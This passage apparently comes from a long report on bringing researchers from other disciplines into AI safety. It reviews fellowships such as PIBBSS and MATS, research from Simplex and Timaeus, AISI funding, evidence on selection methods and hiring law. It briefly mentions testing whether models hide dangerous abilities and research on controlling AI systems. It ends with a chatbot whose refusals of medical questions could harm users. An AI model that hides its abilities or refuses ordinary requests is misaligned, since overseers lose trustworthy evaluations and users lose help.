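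The score of zero was also given very early, and a count made a year later might have been higher. In 2023 one participant, Tamsin Leake, founded Orthogonal, whose unusual agenda was based on giving an AI a mathematically specified goal. Another, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, was on the founding team of Timaeus, which applies a branch of mathematics to neural networks. Refine may have had little to do with either organisation.

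The best-supported lesson from Refine is about recruitment. The organiser asked for "relentlessly resourceful thinkers with unorthodox shapes of minds", but he asked in places where people had already read the same things. Refine hardly tried any new disciplines, so it is weak evidence about whether they would help.

### Pairing outsiders with insiders

Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems (PIBBSS), now Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt), began as a bet that people who study intelligent behaviour in brains, ecosystems or economies know things that would help make AI safe. Its fellowship lasts about three months and pairs each researcher with a mentor from AI alignment. This resembles the long conversation between an outsider and an insider that Duede and Evans recommend. It also exposes fellows to the influence of established mentors, which Refine tried to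 avoid.

The first call for applicants named linguistics, sociology, political economy, legal theory and media studies alongside several natural sciences. The 20 fellows of 2022 had roughly these backgrounds, according to PIBBSS:

| Background | Fellows |
|---|---|
| Philosophy | 5 |
| Physics, complex systems and network theory | 4 |
| Neuroscience and computational cognitive science | 4 |
| Biology | 3 |
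| Economics | 2 |
| Chemistry | 1 |
| Computational social science | 1 |

Only three of the 20 were social scientists, and all three came from economics or computational work. Based on who applied, the organisers say they did badly at attracting people from legal and political theory, institutional economics and analytical sociology, so the shortage began before selection.

Incentives may be part of the reason. The organisers found that fellows with academic careers tended to aim for papers instead of forum posts, so their ideas reached alignment researchers late or not at all. They listed this as a shortcoming and planned to be more careful about accepting people with conflicting incentives. But a legal theorist who wants a job in a law school needs papers, so if the fellowship favours people who can do without them, it will favour those already willing to leave their discipline.

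The organisers judged that 6 to 10 of the 20 fellows made interesting progress, and that the fellowship made a significant difference to 12, many of whom had known little or nothing about AI risk. Of the ten mentors who answered a survey, eight said mentoring had been at least as good a use of their time as the alternative. The organisers reported these results while applying for money to run the fellowship again, but they also acknowledged that little of the progress had turned into published work by the end of the summer, and that some fellows didn't know enough machine learning to connect their discipline to current AI systems.

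By 2024 the fellowship had moved closer to the rest of the field. PIBBSS reports in its retrospective on that year that fellows were more senior, produced more work ready to publish and engaged more with current machine learning. At least seven of the 12 projects it lists were about language models or how neural networks learn. Matthew Clarke, who came from biomedical research, studied sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into many separate features. He found that features often appear together in ways that independent features would not.

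That result is useful, and it may have taken someone with a biologist's habits to look for it. One mentor praised work from the cohort as "a 70th percentile paper in mech interp", judging it by the existing standards of mechanistic interpretability. A fellowship that looks for different ways of thinking can end up supplying well-trained people to an established line of research. The organisers seem to have noticed this risk, because they planned to balance technical and theoretical work better in later cohorts.

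Some fellows changed which questions the field studies. During the 2023 PIBBSS fellowship, Gabriel Weil, a law professor, began working on a proposal to use tort law, the law of compensation for harm, to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. According to PIBBSS, AI safety researchers received the proposal well and Vox covered it.

In mid-2026 PIBBSS said that it had over 73 alumni and that they had gone on to roles in government, AI safety laboratories, universities and independent research. PIBBSS's *Retrospective* on the 2023 fellowship had already mentioned OpenAI and Anthropic among their employers. These outcomes suggest that people from other disciplines can meet AI safety employers' standards. They are much weaker evidence of whether the alumni think differently from their new colleagues, and there is no breakdown by discipline. PIBBSS is again inviting linguists, political theorists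 and people from the humanities to its first winter fellowship, which starts in Cape Town in November 2026.

### Training people in existing agendas

MATS does roughly the opposite of what Refine attempted. Fellows work under mentors from organisations such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Redwood Research. According to MATS's *Winter 2026*, fellows develop their projects with their mentors and become more independent as they go. Those who show promise can apply to continue for a further 6 to 12 months.

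MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes in 2024, and one said the best part was "rapidly internalizing the world-models of experienced alignment researchers". Refine's organiser would have seen this as the problem. However, 82% of alumni rated their peers as the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, compared with 72% for mentorship. If shared assumptions also spread through peers, removing the mentors won't stop those assumptions from spreading.

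Of the survey's 72 respondents, 78% were working on alignment and 68% had published alignment research since starting the programme. Only 46% of alumni replied, and people who had left the field had less reason to answer. In the extreme case where none of the non-respondents were still working on alignment, the share among all alumni would be 36% (0.78 × 0.46).

The newer figures are larger. In 2026 MATS reported that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 were working in AI safety or security, and that 10% of alumni had co-founded active AI safety startups. MATS also reported that by August it had supported over 630 researchers, who had co-authored more than 215 papers with more than 17,000 citations. That is about 79 citations per paper, but mentors are often co-authors, so the average reflects their ideas and reputations as well as the fellows' work.

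These numbers are good evidence that MATS helps people do research the field already values, but not that it is better than PIBBSS at finding new approaches, since neither programme publishes a count of those. MATS also chooses from a much larger group of people who want to work in AI safety, and many of them would probably have entered the field without it.

The programmes also differ less than they appear to. MATS counts Timaeus and Simplex among the organisations its alumni co-founded, and both are built on ideas from outside AI safety. PIBBSS also counts the research behind Simplex as its own output. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, a quick and partly subjective analysis of more than 600 alumni on LinkedIn, found that about one in five had done more than one fellowship. Adding up each programme's successes would therefore count many of the same people twice.

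Students of established mentors went on to start organisations like Timaeus and Simplex, which suggests that such mentorship doesn't make it impossible to think of a different agenda. It might still make different agendas rarer. The founders may also have had their ideas before they joined MATS, and used the programme to get money, contacts and a hearing.

MATS now says it wants people whom the usual routes overlook, including technical researchers with no experience of machine learning. Its new Residency supports ambitious agendas for 6 to 24 months and requires neither a doctorate nor a background in AI safety. The longer stay could matter more than the lack of formal requirements, because three months is very little time to learn a new field and also change it.

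### A theory of prediction from physics

Simplex is built on computational mechanics, a theory physicists developed to work out what an observer must remember about the past to predict the future as well as possible.

Suppose a machine has a hidden switch. The machine prints a 1 with probability 10% when the switch is in position A and 80% when it is in position B. Otherwise it prints a 0. After each symbol, the switch has a 10% chance of flipping. An observer who starts out thinking both positions are equally likely and sees a 1 should think that the switch was at B with probability 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or 89%. After allowing for a flip, the chance that it is at B now is 0.89 × 0.9 + 0.11 × 0.1, or about 81%. An ideal observer updates this number, called a belief state, after every symbol.

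In 2024 Adam Shai and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences from machines of this kind. They trained the networks only to predict the next symbol and gave them no information about the hidden states. The researchers then used a simple linear calculation to recover the ideal observer's beliefs from each network's internal activity. The recovered beliefs formed the intricate geometric pattern that the theory predicts.

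Interpretability researchers often lack an advance prediction of what they should find inside a network, and this gives them one. It could matter for safety if the same approach showed what an AI system believes about its situation. But Shai and colleagues knew the hidden states because they had built the machines. Nobody knows the hidden states behind ordinary human writing, so extending the approach to a commercial language model would be a large step.

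### Geometry and learning in stages

Timaeus works on singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed using algebraic geometry. In neural networks, different parameter settings can give the same predictions, which classical statistics usually assumes can't happen. Even in the tiny model y = a × b × x, if the right answer is always 0, any setting with a = 0 or b = 0 is correct.

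Watanabe showed how to measure the complexity of such a model. For a given group of parameter settings, a quantity called the free energy is approximately

F = nL + λ log n

where

- n is the number of training examples,
- L is the average error per example,
- λ is the learning coefficient, which is lower for simpler solutions.

In classical statistics, λ is half the number of parameters. That would be 1 for the tiny model, but the true value is only 1/2 because so many parameter settings do equally well. A Bayesian learner assigns more probability to solutions with low free energy.

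Suppose a crude solution has L = 0.50 and λ = 5, and a more accurate but more complicated one has L = 0.48 and λ = 20. Using natural logarithms:

| Training examples | F of the crude solution | F of the accurate solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 535 | 618 |
| 10,000 | 5,046 | 4,984 |

Learning favours the crude solution with 1,000 examples and the accurate one with 10,000. The theory therefore predicts that learning can change suddenly. Such changes would matter for safety if a dangerous ability could appear during one.

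Jesse Hoogland and colleagues looked for these stages by estimating a local version of λ while they trained a small language model. The stages they found matched changes in what the model had learned. It learned common pairs of words first, then longer phrases, and then how to repeat patterns from earlier in the text. This is encouraging, but the theory describes Bayesian learners, whereas engineers train networks by adjusting the parameters a little at a time. How far the theory applies to networks trained this way is still an empirical question.

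PIBBSS brought in another mathematician for this work, Yevgeny Liokumovich, an assistant professor at the University of Toronto. He worked out further terms in the approximation during the 2024 fellowship. PIBBSS thinks he might not have moved into the area otherwise. He could use the mathematics he already knew, so he is a good example of an outsider recruited for his tools.

### Have these ideas changed how others work?

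According to PIBBSS, the post about Shai and colleagues' results was at the time the most upvoted research post of 2024 on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Both research lines now have their own organisations. PrincInt has advertised a postdoctoral position applying methods from mathematics and physics to interpretability.

These ideas have found an audience and created some jobs, which Ben-David and Collins would consider important. But an upvote takes almost no effort, and people who take a job at Simplex or Timaeus have already chosen the new approach. A paradigm change would require researchers at other organisations to give up some of their own methods, or at least start judging their results by the new theory. The evidence that this has happened is much weaker than the evidence of interest in the ideas.

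Both lines of research also came from mathematical disciplines fairly close to machine learning. Their success so far supports recruiting physicists and mathematicians, but it is little evidence for or against recruiting sociologists or lawyers, whose contributions would probably be quite different.

### Money for other disciplines

The largest recent attempt to involve other disciplines is the Alignment Project, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched in July 2025. It pays researchers to work on alignment without asking them to join a training programme. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the project's first round received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The total funding available has grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The 60 selected projects cover mathematics, learning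 theory, economics, cognitive science and other fields.

Two of the grants show what AISI hopes to bring in from other fields. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT study how rules, incentives and information affect behaviour. They and their colleagues will use methods from that work to study how people could control AI systems, including what happens when designers can make a system forget things. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution, which might let developers predict and steer what a model learns.

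Bergemann and Morris can keep their professorships, expertise and reputations while working on a new problem. This avoids much of what seems to put researchers who change fields at such a disadvantage in Hill and colleagues' data. The number of applications suggests that academics will consider alignment if someone pays for it, although Hill and colleagues found that grants often fail to draw scientists far from their usual topics. Some applicants already worked in the field. One of the grants went to LawZero, the non-profit that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio founded to develop safer AI.

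Private foundations have spent less on this. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, recommended three grants totalling $1.69 million for the PIBBSS fellowship in May 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)*. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *TWCF Launches Three Global Diverse Intelligences Hubs* describes plans to adapt methods from psychology to test how AI systems perform and make decisions. Safety researchers could use such tests, but the funding isn't intended for that.

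It is too early to judge the Alignment Project's results. AISI's reviewers assessed each proposal for relevance and feasibility as well as innovation, which should keep out much bad work but may also keep out proposals that question what counts as relevant. AISI is better placed than Refine to find out whether its funding made a difference, because it shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60, and could follow the other 41 as a rough comparison group.

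## How can an organisation widen recruitment without lowering its technical standards?

An AI safety team that recruits from other disciplines will get applicants whose degrees, papers and referees it doesn't know how to judge. But these are only signs of ability, and the technical standard is the level of ability the job requires, so an organisation can keep the standard fixed while changing how it assesses applicants. Research on hiring in other occupations gives fairly good guidance on how to do this. There is much less evidence from AI safety, and most of it concerns MATS.

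### What does the job require?

Suppose a team needs someone to test whether language models hide dangerous abilities. Its job advertisement might ask for a doctorate in machine learning, two conference papers and a reference from a known safety researcher. The work consists of writing and debugging experiments, thinking of innocent explanations for a suspicious result, noticing when a sample is too small, and explaining the findings. An experimental psychologist with none of those credentials might do most of this well.

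Credentials carry some information, since writing a paper takes some of the same skills as the work, but they also depend on opportunity. In its guide for applicants, MATS says that specific references from known researchers, professors or reputable professionals are significant signals of fit. A linguist can easily find a professor to vouch for her, but probably not one the mentors have heard of. MATS reduces this problem a little by sending referees a form with its own questions instead of asking for a letter, which makes the answers easier to compare.

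The team should first list what the new person will do in the first year. For each task, it decides how well the person must do it, and whether they need to be able to on the first day or could learn in time. The team should write this down before it sees any applicants, because otherwise it can easily ask more of applicants from unfamiliar backgrounds without noticing.

An organisation can also require a minimum score without ranking applicants by score. In US medical schools, 93% of students who entered with grade averages of 2.80–2.99 and admission test scores of 502–505 graduate within five years, compared with 97% of those with the highest grades and scores. Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues, in *Admissions to MD-PhD programs* (2025), conclude that the test works like a pass mark, because scores well above it add little. The schools presumably admitted low scorers who had other strengths,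 so the true difference is probably larger. Still, if extra points above a minimum matter little, an employer can use other criteria, such as knowledge of a method that nobody on the team knows, to choose among the applicants who pass.

For its winter 2024–25 programme, MATS had 12 advisers rate 87 prospective mentors out of 10. It generally accepted those who averaged at least 7, and chose some of those between 5 and 7 to make the research more varied, partly to offset possible biases among the advisers. The mentors then chose the fellows. A programme whose mentors all work on similar problems will tend to choose similar fellows, however widely it advertises.

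### What is a larger pool worth?

Refine advertised mainly to effective altruists and rationalists, and got applicants who had read the same things. MATS has since advertised more widely. In June 2026, it sent the call for its autumn programme to DMANET, a mailing list for researchers in discrete mathematics and algorithms, and to Corpora, a list for people who study language using large collections of text (MATS, 2026). Mathematicians and linguists who never visit LessWrong could see the call, though MATS hasn't published how many applied because of it.

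A larger pool lets an organisation be more selective. Suppose it has 50 places and 500 applicants, and takes the 50 with the highest selection scores. If the scores are normally distributed, the average score of this top 10% is 1.755 standard deviations above the mean. If the organisation attracts another 500 applicants, it can take the top 5%, whose average score is 2.063 standard deviations above the mean.

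How much this improves performance depends on the predictive validity of the score, which is its correlation with later performance. At a validity of 0.4, the gain is

0.4 × (2.063 − 1.755) ≈ 0.12 standard deviations,

which is enough to move a typical employee from the 50th percentile of performance to about the 55th.

This assumes that the new applicants resemble the old ones. If the 500 new applicants instead scored half a standard deviation lower on average, the best 50 of the 1,000 would average about 1.87, and about a quarter of them would come from the new group. The gain in performance would fall to about 0.05 standard deviations.

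The average score of the best 50 applicants can't go down, because the organisation can still choose the original 50. But assessing twice as many people costs more, and the score may not mean the same thing for both groups. For example, a test written for computer scientists might understate what a linguist could do after a month of practice, so the organisation would turn away linguists it should have hired.

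An unsigned analysis of admissions to MATS (2026) gives an idea of the scale. It consists of 31 short reports dated 10 May 2026, which a language model appears to have written from the programme's records. MATS may not have meant to publish them, so the figures need some caution. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports that completed applications rose from 1,296 to 2,210 between consecutive intakes. With 120 places each time, the acceptance rate would have fallen from 9.3% to 5.4%, which is close to the change in the example.

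The analysis also concludes that the pool of applicants limits the quality of fellows more than the scoring rule does. Its evidence is that mentors' average ratings hardly changed over four intakes, even though the selection process changed. This is weak evidence, because mentors may rate fellows by comparing them with others in the same intake, in which case the average would stay the same even if each intake were better than the last.

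### Which selection methods predict performance?

Psychologists have measured the validity of selection methods for about a century. A 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter was the standard summary until Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022) that many of its figures were too high. The table gives both sets of estimates, taken from *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), by Sackett, Zhang and colleagues. Validity varies between workplaces, and they estimate that it is above the figure in the last column in about nine out of ten.

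| Method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Exceeded in about 90% of settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

Sackett and colleagues have since lowered the figure for cognitive tests again, to 0.23.

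In the methods near the top, candidates do or discuss the work itself. Years of experience are close to useless for choosing between candidates, which is encouraging for organisations that want to hire newcomers. But this figure only covers how long people have worked, so it doesn't show that a background in alignment is no better than one in chemistry.

Improving the test can help more than enlarging the pool. If an organisation hires the top 10% of applicants and replaces an unstructured interview with a structured one, the expected gain in job performance is 1.755 × (0.42 − 0.19), or about 0.40 standard deviations, more than three times the gain from doubling the number of applicants. Combining methods also helps. Sackett and colleagues averaged over all combinations of one to five common methods and found a mean validity of 0.47, not far below the 0.51 in the older figures.

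These figures mostly measure how well a method predicts supervisors' ratings. Those ratings are a reasonable measure for most jobs, but less so for an organisation looking for someone to challenge how it works. A supervisor who thinks a new research direction is a mistake will give the researcher pursuing it a low rating, so a test that predicts such ratings well will help screen out people with unwelcome ideas.

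### Why the estimates fell

The two sets of figures differ mainly because of range restriction. An employer sees how the people it hired perform, but not how the rejected applicants would have performed. If it hired only high scorers, their scores are close together, and the remaining differences say little about who will do well. The correlation among all applicants, r, shrinks among those hired to

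r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

where u is the spread of scores among the people hired divided by the spread among all applicants. If an employer hires the top 10% by score, u is about 0.41. A validity of 0.40 among applicants then appears as a correlation of only 0.18 among employees.

Researchers try to undo this by correcting the correlation upwards. Sackett and colleagues argue that earlier reviews corrected too much. The reviews estimated u from studies in which employers had used the test to choose people, then applied the same correction to every study. But in about 80% of the studies, researchers had tested existing employees whom the employer had hired in some other way. These employees' scores would usually be almost as spread out as those of applicants, so these studies needed little correction.

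*To correct or not to correct for range restriction* (Oh, Mendoza and Le, 2023) objects that most of the new estimates are not corrected for range restriction. Employers who didn't use a particular test may still have selected for the ability it measures, for instance by looking at grades. *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"* (Sackett, Berry and colleagues) answers that such selection matters much only if the test correlates at about 0.70 or more with the method the employer used, and different methods rarely correlate above 0.50.

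They also cite an older review of cognitive tests, in which the average uncorrected correlation was 0.34 for existing employees, 0.30 for applicants whose employers ignored the test, and 0.26 for applicants whose employers used it. This supports their view that range restriction is worse where employers select on the test. *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* also favours correcting for it whenever data on the applicants exist.

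The revised figures are probably somewhat too low, because some range restriction must remain uncorrected. The dispute matters most for cognitive tests. On both sets of estimates, structured interviews and work samples predict job performance better than unstructured interviews and years of experience do, so an organisation can act on that before the dispute is settled.

### Work samples for people from other fields

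A work sample is a short version of the job. For the post testing language models, every candidate could get the same working program, data file and surprising result. They would list the most likely mistakes, check one of them and propose the next experiment. Two assessors who don't know the candidate's background would mark each answer separately, using a guide written in advance.

But a work sample can bring back the requirement the organisation was trying to drop. Sackett and colleagues point out that work samples and knowledge tests don't generally suit entry-level jobs where people learn the skills after they start. A physicist who has never used standard neural-network software will fail a timed exercise in it, even if she could learn it in three weeks. The sample should therefore test what the organisation doesn't plan to teach. In this case, the organisation could supply the code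 and let candidates use the documentation.

Long tests also put people off. One MATS research group has asked applicants for about 12 hours of research. That is probably quite a good test of research ability, but a student can fit it in much more easily than a doctor with children can. If 300 people did it, they would spend 3,600 hours in total, and most would get nothing for it. Giving everyone a short test, then paying the few who do well to take a longer one, would exclude fewer people.

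A work sample will not necessarily make the staff more ethnically varied either. In Sackett and colleagues' US data, white people scored on average 0.67 standard deviations higher than black people on work samples and 0.23 higher in structured interviews. If scores in both groups are normally distributed and equally spread, and the pass mark is set so that 10% of white applicants pass, about 2.5% of black applicants would pass the work sample and 6.5% the interview. These gaps may reflect unequal schooling or faults in the tests, and their size will differ for researchers. On these figures, though, structured interviews are both more valid and fairer than work samples.

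### Interviewing to a fixed structure

In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same questions about the job, and interviewers score each answer against written descriptions of good and bad ones. Interviewers for the same post might ask, "Tell us about a time when a result you believed turned out to be wrong." Candidates would score well for explaining how they found the mistake and what they changed afterwards, and poorly for blaming the data or describing no real mistake. A biologist, an economist and a programmer could all answer from their own experience.

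Interviewers should write down their scores before they discuss the candidate, because the most senior person's opinion may otherwise sway the others. They should also drop questions that mainly test whether the candidate belongs to the AI safety community, such as which forums the candidate reads. If a job requires knowledge of arguments about AI risk, the organisation can send all candidates the same short reading and ask them to criticise it.

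For its winter 2027 programme, MATS combines standardised tests with mentors' own judgement. Every applicant takes a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning. Applicants who advance in the empirical research track may take standard tests of research taste and technical skill, including 3 to 5 hours of coding. Mentors then run their own interviews and work tests and rank the applicants, and the applicants rank the mentors' research groups.

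MATS said of its previous intake that its standard tests measure the skills most predictive of success in certain tracks. MATS's unsigned analysis *A2 — Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* gives only limited support for this. It found that the research-taste test was the most useful addition to the overall score, but the improvement was small and could have been due to chance. It also measured success by whether mentors wanted to work with the applicant, not by how the applicant later performed.

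### A formula that discounts outside experience

The analysis also gives the formula that produced that overall score for empirical research in summer 2026, when language models graded the applications. The score was

0.50·m·R + 0.35·T + 0.15·S

where R is research skill, T is technical skill, S is soft skills such as communication, and m depends on how relevant the applicant's experience was to the research groups they had applied to. The multiplier m was 1.0 for direct experience, 0.85 for adjacent experience and 0.60 for distant experience.

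Here are two invented applicants, scored out of 10.

| Applicant | R | T | S | m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct experience | 7 | 6 | 6 | 1.0 | 3.5 + 2.1 + 0.9 = 6.5 |
| Distant experience | 9 | 7 | 7 | 0.60 | 2.7 + 2.45 + 1.05 = 6.2 |

The applicant with distant experience scores higher on all three measures but still ranks below the other applicant. With his current technical and soft skill scores, he would need a 10 for research to tie. If his technical and soft skills had been rated 6, like the other applicant's, even a 10 for research would not have been enough.

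Some discount may be justified. Hill and colleagues found that researchers' work has less impact the further they move from their earlier work, and someone who has done excellent research on proteins may take a while to do good research on language models. But we can't infer from this whether m should be 0.60 or 0.95. A programme that wants new research agendas, rather than people to carry out existing ones, has less reason to use a discount.

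MATS's *A3 — Are the composite weights right?* reports that the formula's weights were set by judgement. It tested other weights and called the existing ones "essentially optimal" because no alternative was noticeably better at predicting which applicants the mentors would rank. This check is circular because, if mentors prefer people with direct experience, a formula that favours direct experience will predict their choices well whether or not those people do better research.

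To test the multiplier properly, a programme would need to compare research scores with later performance, separately for people with direct and distant experience. Suppose each extra point for research goes with 0.30 points of performance for people with direct experience and 0.18 for people with distant experience. A multiplier of 0.60 (0.18 / 0.30) would then be about right, provided the groups perform similarly in other respects. The test would require admitting enough people with distant experience, which the multiplier makes harder.

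### Did the coding test fail?

MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares applicants' scores on an online coding test sold by CodeSignal with admission decisions and mentors' later ratings in three intakes. In a random pair of one admitted and one rejected applicant, the admitted applicant had the higher score 70% to 78% of the time. But among fellows, the correlation between coding scores and mentors' ratings was −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02 in the three intakes. The analysis recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight.

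MATS had used the test to choose these fellows, so range restriction would weaken any correlation. The samples were also small, at 57, 70 and 71 people. The weighted average correlation is about −0.09, with a margin of error of roughly ±0.14. If the test had a validity of 0.40 and MATS had picked the top 10% on test scores alone, we would expect a correlation of 0.18. Simple range restriction therefore would not fully explain the observed correlation if the test were that good.

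But MATS also looked at other qualities. Suppose it admits Ann, who scored 9 for coding and 6 for research ideas, and Ben, who scored 6 and 9. If both skills matter equally, their mentors will rate them equally, and the coding score will look useless. Yet Ann differs only in coding from a rejected applicant who scored 6 on both.

The data weakly support this. Fellows with higher coding scores got lower ratings for commitment to the programme's mission in all three intakes (correlations of −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14). We would expect this pattern if MATS admitted weaker coders mostly when they seemed very committed, though good coders may instead care less about the mission. The results are some evidence that ranking admitted fellows by coding score is pointless, but they don't show what would happen if MATS admitted people who can hardly code.

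The study of American MD-PhD programmes, which train doctors to do research, has a similar problem on a much larger scale. Brass and colleagues analysed 4,659 graduates nationally and 593 former students at two schools. Grades, admission test scores and time spent between college and medical school did not predict how long students took, whether they dropped out, how much they published or whether they ended up in research. At the two schools, even the admissions committees' overall scores, which considered interviews, added no predictive power.

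Brass and colleagues note that the study included only admitted students, whose scores may have been too similar to predict anything. Range restriction should be milder here than at MATS, since about 700 of 1,800 applicants enrol each year, and some students had quite low grades. But those students presumably had other strengths, as Ben did. Several of the outcomes also depend on which career people want. A brilliant researcher who decides to treat patients full time counts as a failure by these measures, so we can learn little from the study about how to test technical ability.

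### Checking later performance

The best way to avoid range restriction is to admit some people regardless of their score. Yale EA, a student effective altruism group, found that its interview scores didn't predict how engaged people became in its fellowship. One autumn it ended up admitting everyone it interviewed, so a follow-up analysis could cover the whole group.

A research organisation can't do that, but it could fill a few places by lottery among people who meet its minimum. Detecting a correlation of 0.4 with 80% probability takes about 47 people, so at five places per intake it would need almost ten intakes. Several organisations that used the same test could reach that number sooner by pooling their results. They could also follow the careers of people they narrowly rejected, although the rejection itself may affect what those people do next.

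How an organisation measures performance matters as much as the test. MATS mentors rate fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. A newcomer from another field will probably start with a lower rating for knowledge of AI safety, even if her research is good. The analysis also found that the four ratings mostly rise and fall together, which suggests that mentors form a general impression of a fellow and let it shape every rating. MATS also has a useful second measure. It decides who can stay for an extension partly through double-blind reviews of fellows' work, in which fellows and reviewers don't know each other's identities (MATS, 2026).

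Even with good measures, applications will only partly predict how well people do. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports that information from applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in three intakes, although its text says less than 25%, which two of those figures contradict. Some of this is chance, because the analyses of the later two intakes seem to have used nine measures for 67 and 55 people, and nine random numbers per person would explain about 14% and 17% of the variation in groups of that size.

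MATS's *Part C — Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* reports that the most consistently helpful information was an assessor's view of the applicant's publications, which predicted both mentors' ratings and whether fellows published later. An organisation that ignored publications when hiring researchers would therefore lose some useful information. It could still read a candidate's best paper from any field instead of counting papers in its own.

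### Training what people can learn

Time spent on training matters less in a longer post. Suppose a physicist in a two-year post needs three months to learn machine-learning engineering. She then has 21 productive months and a trained candidate has 24, so she is the better choice if her work in those months is more than about 14% more valuable (24 / 21 ≈ 1.14). In a six-month post, her work would have to be more than twice as valuable. Short fellowships therefore favour people who already know the tools, even if the organisers want newcomers.

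An organisation can also apply its technical standard after training. Fellows who want to stay on at MATS after the 12-week main programme must have done good work and have a mentor's endorsement, and about 80% of those who apply succeed. This lets MATS take some risks in admissions without committing to people who turn out not to suit the work. But experienced professionals may be unwilling to leave a secure job for a 12-week trial.

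The training should focus on tools rather than on which problems the team thinks are worth working on, so that newcomers keep their different outlook. This is hard to do completely, because the people teaching the tools have opinions about how to use them.

### Choosing candidates of uncertain promise

An organisation that has hired only computer scientists knows roughly how well they perform, but not how well anthropologists would. If it always picks the candidate with the best predicted performance, it may never find out. In *Hiring as Exploration* (2020), the economists Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman treat hiring as a choice between using what an employer already knows and learning something new. The program they built to screen applications to a large American company gives extra credit to candidates whose performance is hard to predict.

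In a simplified version of such a rule, an organisation adds one standard error to each group's success rate and recruits from the group with the higher total. Suppose it has tried 100 computer scientists and four anthropologists, and 30 of the computer scientists and one of the anthropologists did very well. The success rates are 30% and 25%, so the safe choice is another computer scientist. But the standard error is about 5 percentage points for computer scientists and 22 for anthropologists, which makes the totals 35% and 47%, so the organisation tries another anthropologist. If 10 out of 40 anthropologists eventually do well, their total falls to 32% and the organisation goes back to preferring computer scientists.

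Li, Raymond and Bergman found that their program chose interviewees who were more demographically varied and more likely to be hired than those the company's recruiters chose. A conventional program that picked the candidates it rated highest also improved hiring rates, but selected far fewer black and Hispanic applicants. This is good evidence that an employer can sometimes get better and more varied candidates at once. But the researchers mainly measured quality by whether the company hired the person, not by how well the person then did the job. The company also received far more applications than any AI safety organisation does, so it could learn faster from its mistakes.

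A small organisation could reserve a few places for candidates who meet its minimum technical standard and come from backgrounds it has rarely recruited from. It would lose little by choosing them from near the cut-off, where scores don't distinguish well between candidates. It would need to record how those people did to learn anything from the risk.

### What the law allows

An organisation can generally reserve places for linguists or economists, because disciplinary background is not a protected characteristic under US federal or British law. The law on demographic preferences is much stricter, and an organisation can't use discipline as a cover for choosing people by sex or ethnicity.

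In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers with 15 or more employees to hire or reject people because of their race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held unanimously that members of majority groups don't have to meet a higher standard of proof than others. Supreme Court decisions from 1979 and 1987 allow limited plans to correct marked imbalances in traditionally segregated jobs, but relying on those decisions is now risky. In 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, said that an interest in diversity doesn't justify choosing someone by race or sex. A fellowship may not count as employment, but another federal law, Section 1981, forbids racial discrimination in contracts, and in 2024 an appeals court applied it to a grant competition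 open only to black women.

US employers can still advertise in more places and give everyone the same job-related test. Title VII restricts tests that disproportionately exclude one group, unless the employer can show the test is related to the job and necessary for the business. A 2025 executive order told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but rejected applicants can still sue. A test is easier to defend if the employer has checked its scores against later job performance.

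In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 lets organisations take proportionate steps to help under-represented or disadvantaged groups, such as targeted advertising or training. When choosing whom to hire, an employer may prefer a candidate from such a group only if that person is as well qualified as the other candidate. The preference must be proportionate, and the employer can't have a policy of always favouring the group. (Employers may treat disabled candidates more favourably without meeting these conditions.)

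A pass mark doesn't make everyone above it equally qualified in this sense. Cheshire Police treated candidates who had passed its interview as equal, then favoured those from under-represented groups. In 2019 an employment tribunal ruled that it had discriminated against a white heterosexual man who had done well in the interview. A British research organisation can therefore choose the linguist over the computer scientist if both meet a minimum standard, but it can't choose a woman over a man who did better this way.

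## How can non-technical research improve technical work?

A psychologist or philosopher on a technical team is probably most useful working on questions that engineers keep running into and can't settle with engineering, such as what counts as harm, whether a test measures what it is meant to, and how people will respond to a system. If they learned to program instead, the team would only gain another engineer.

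### Questions that a benchmark can't answer

Suppose a team wants its chatbot to give less dangerous medical advice. It writes 1,000 questions, labels 400 of them as dangerous to answer, and trains the chatbot until it refuses 98% of those. Whether the chatbot is now safer depends on the labels. Someone who asks how much paracetamol is too much may be planning an overdose or checking a child's dose, and in the second case a refusal could harm the child. Weighing these risks is partly a moral question. There is also the empirical question of what people do after a refusal, which the benchmark has no data on.

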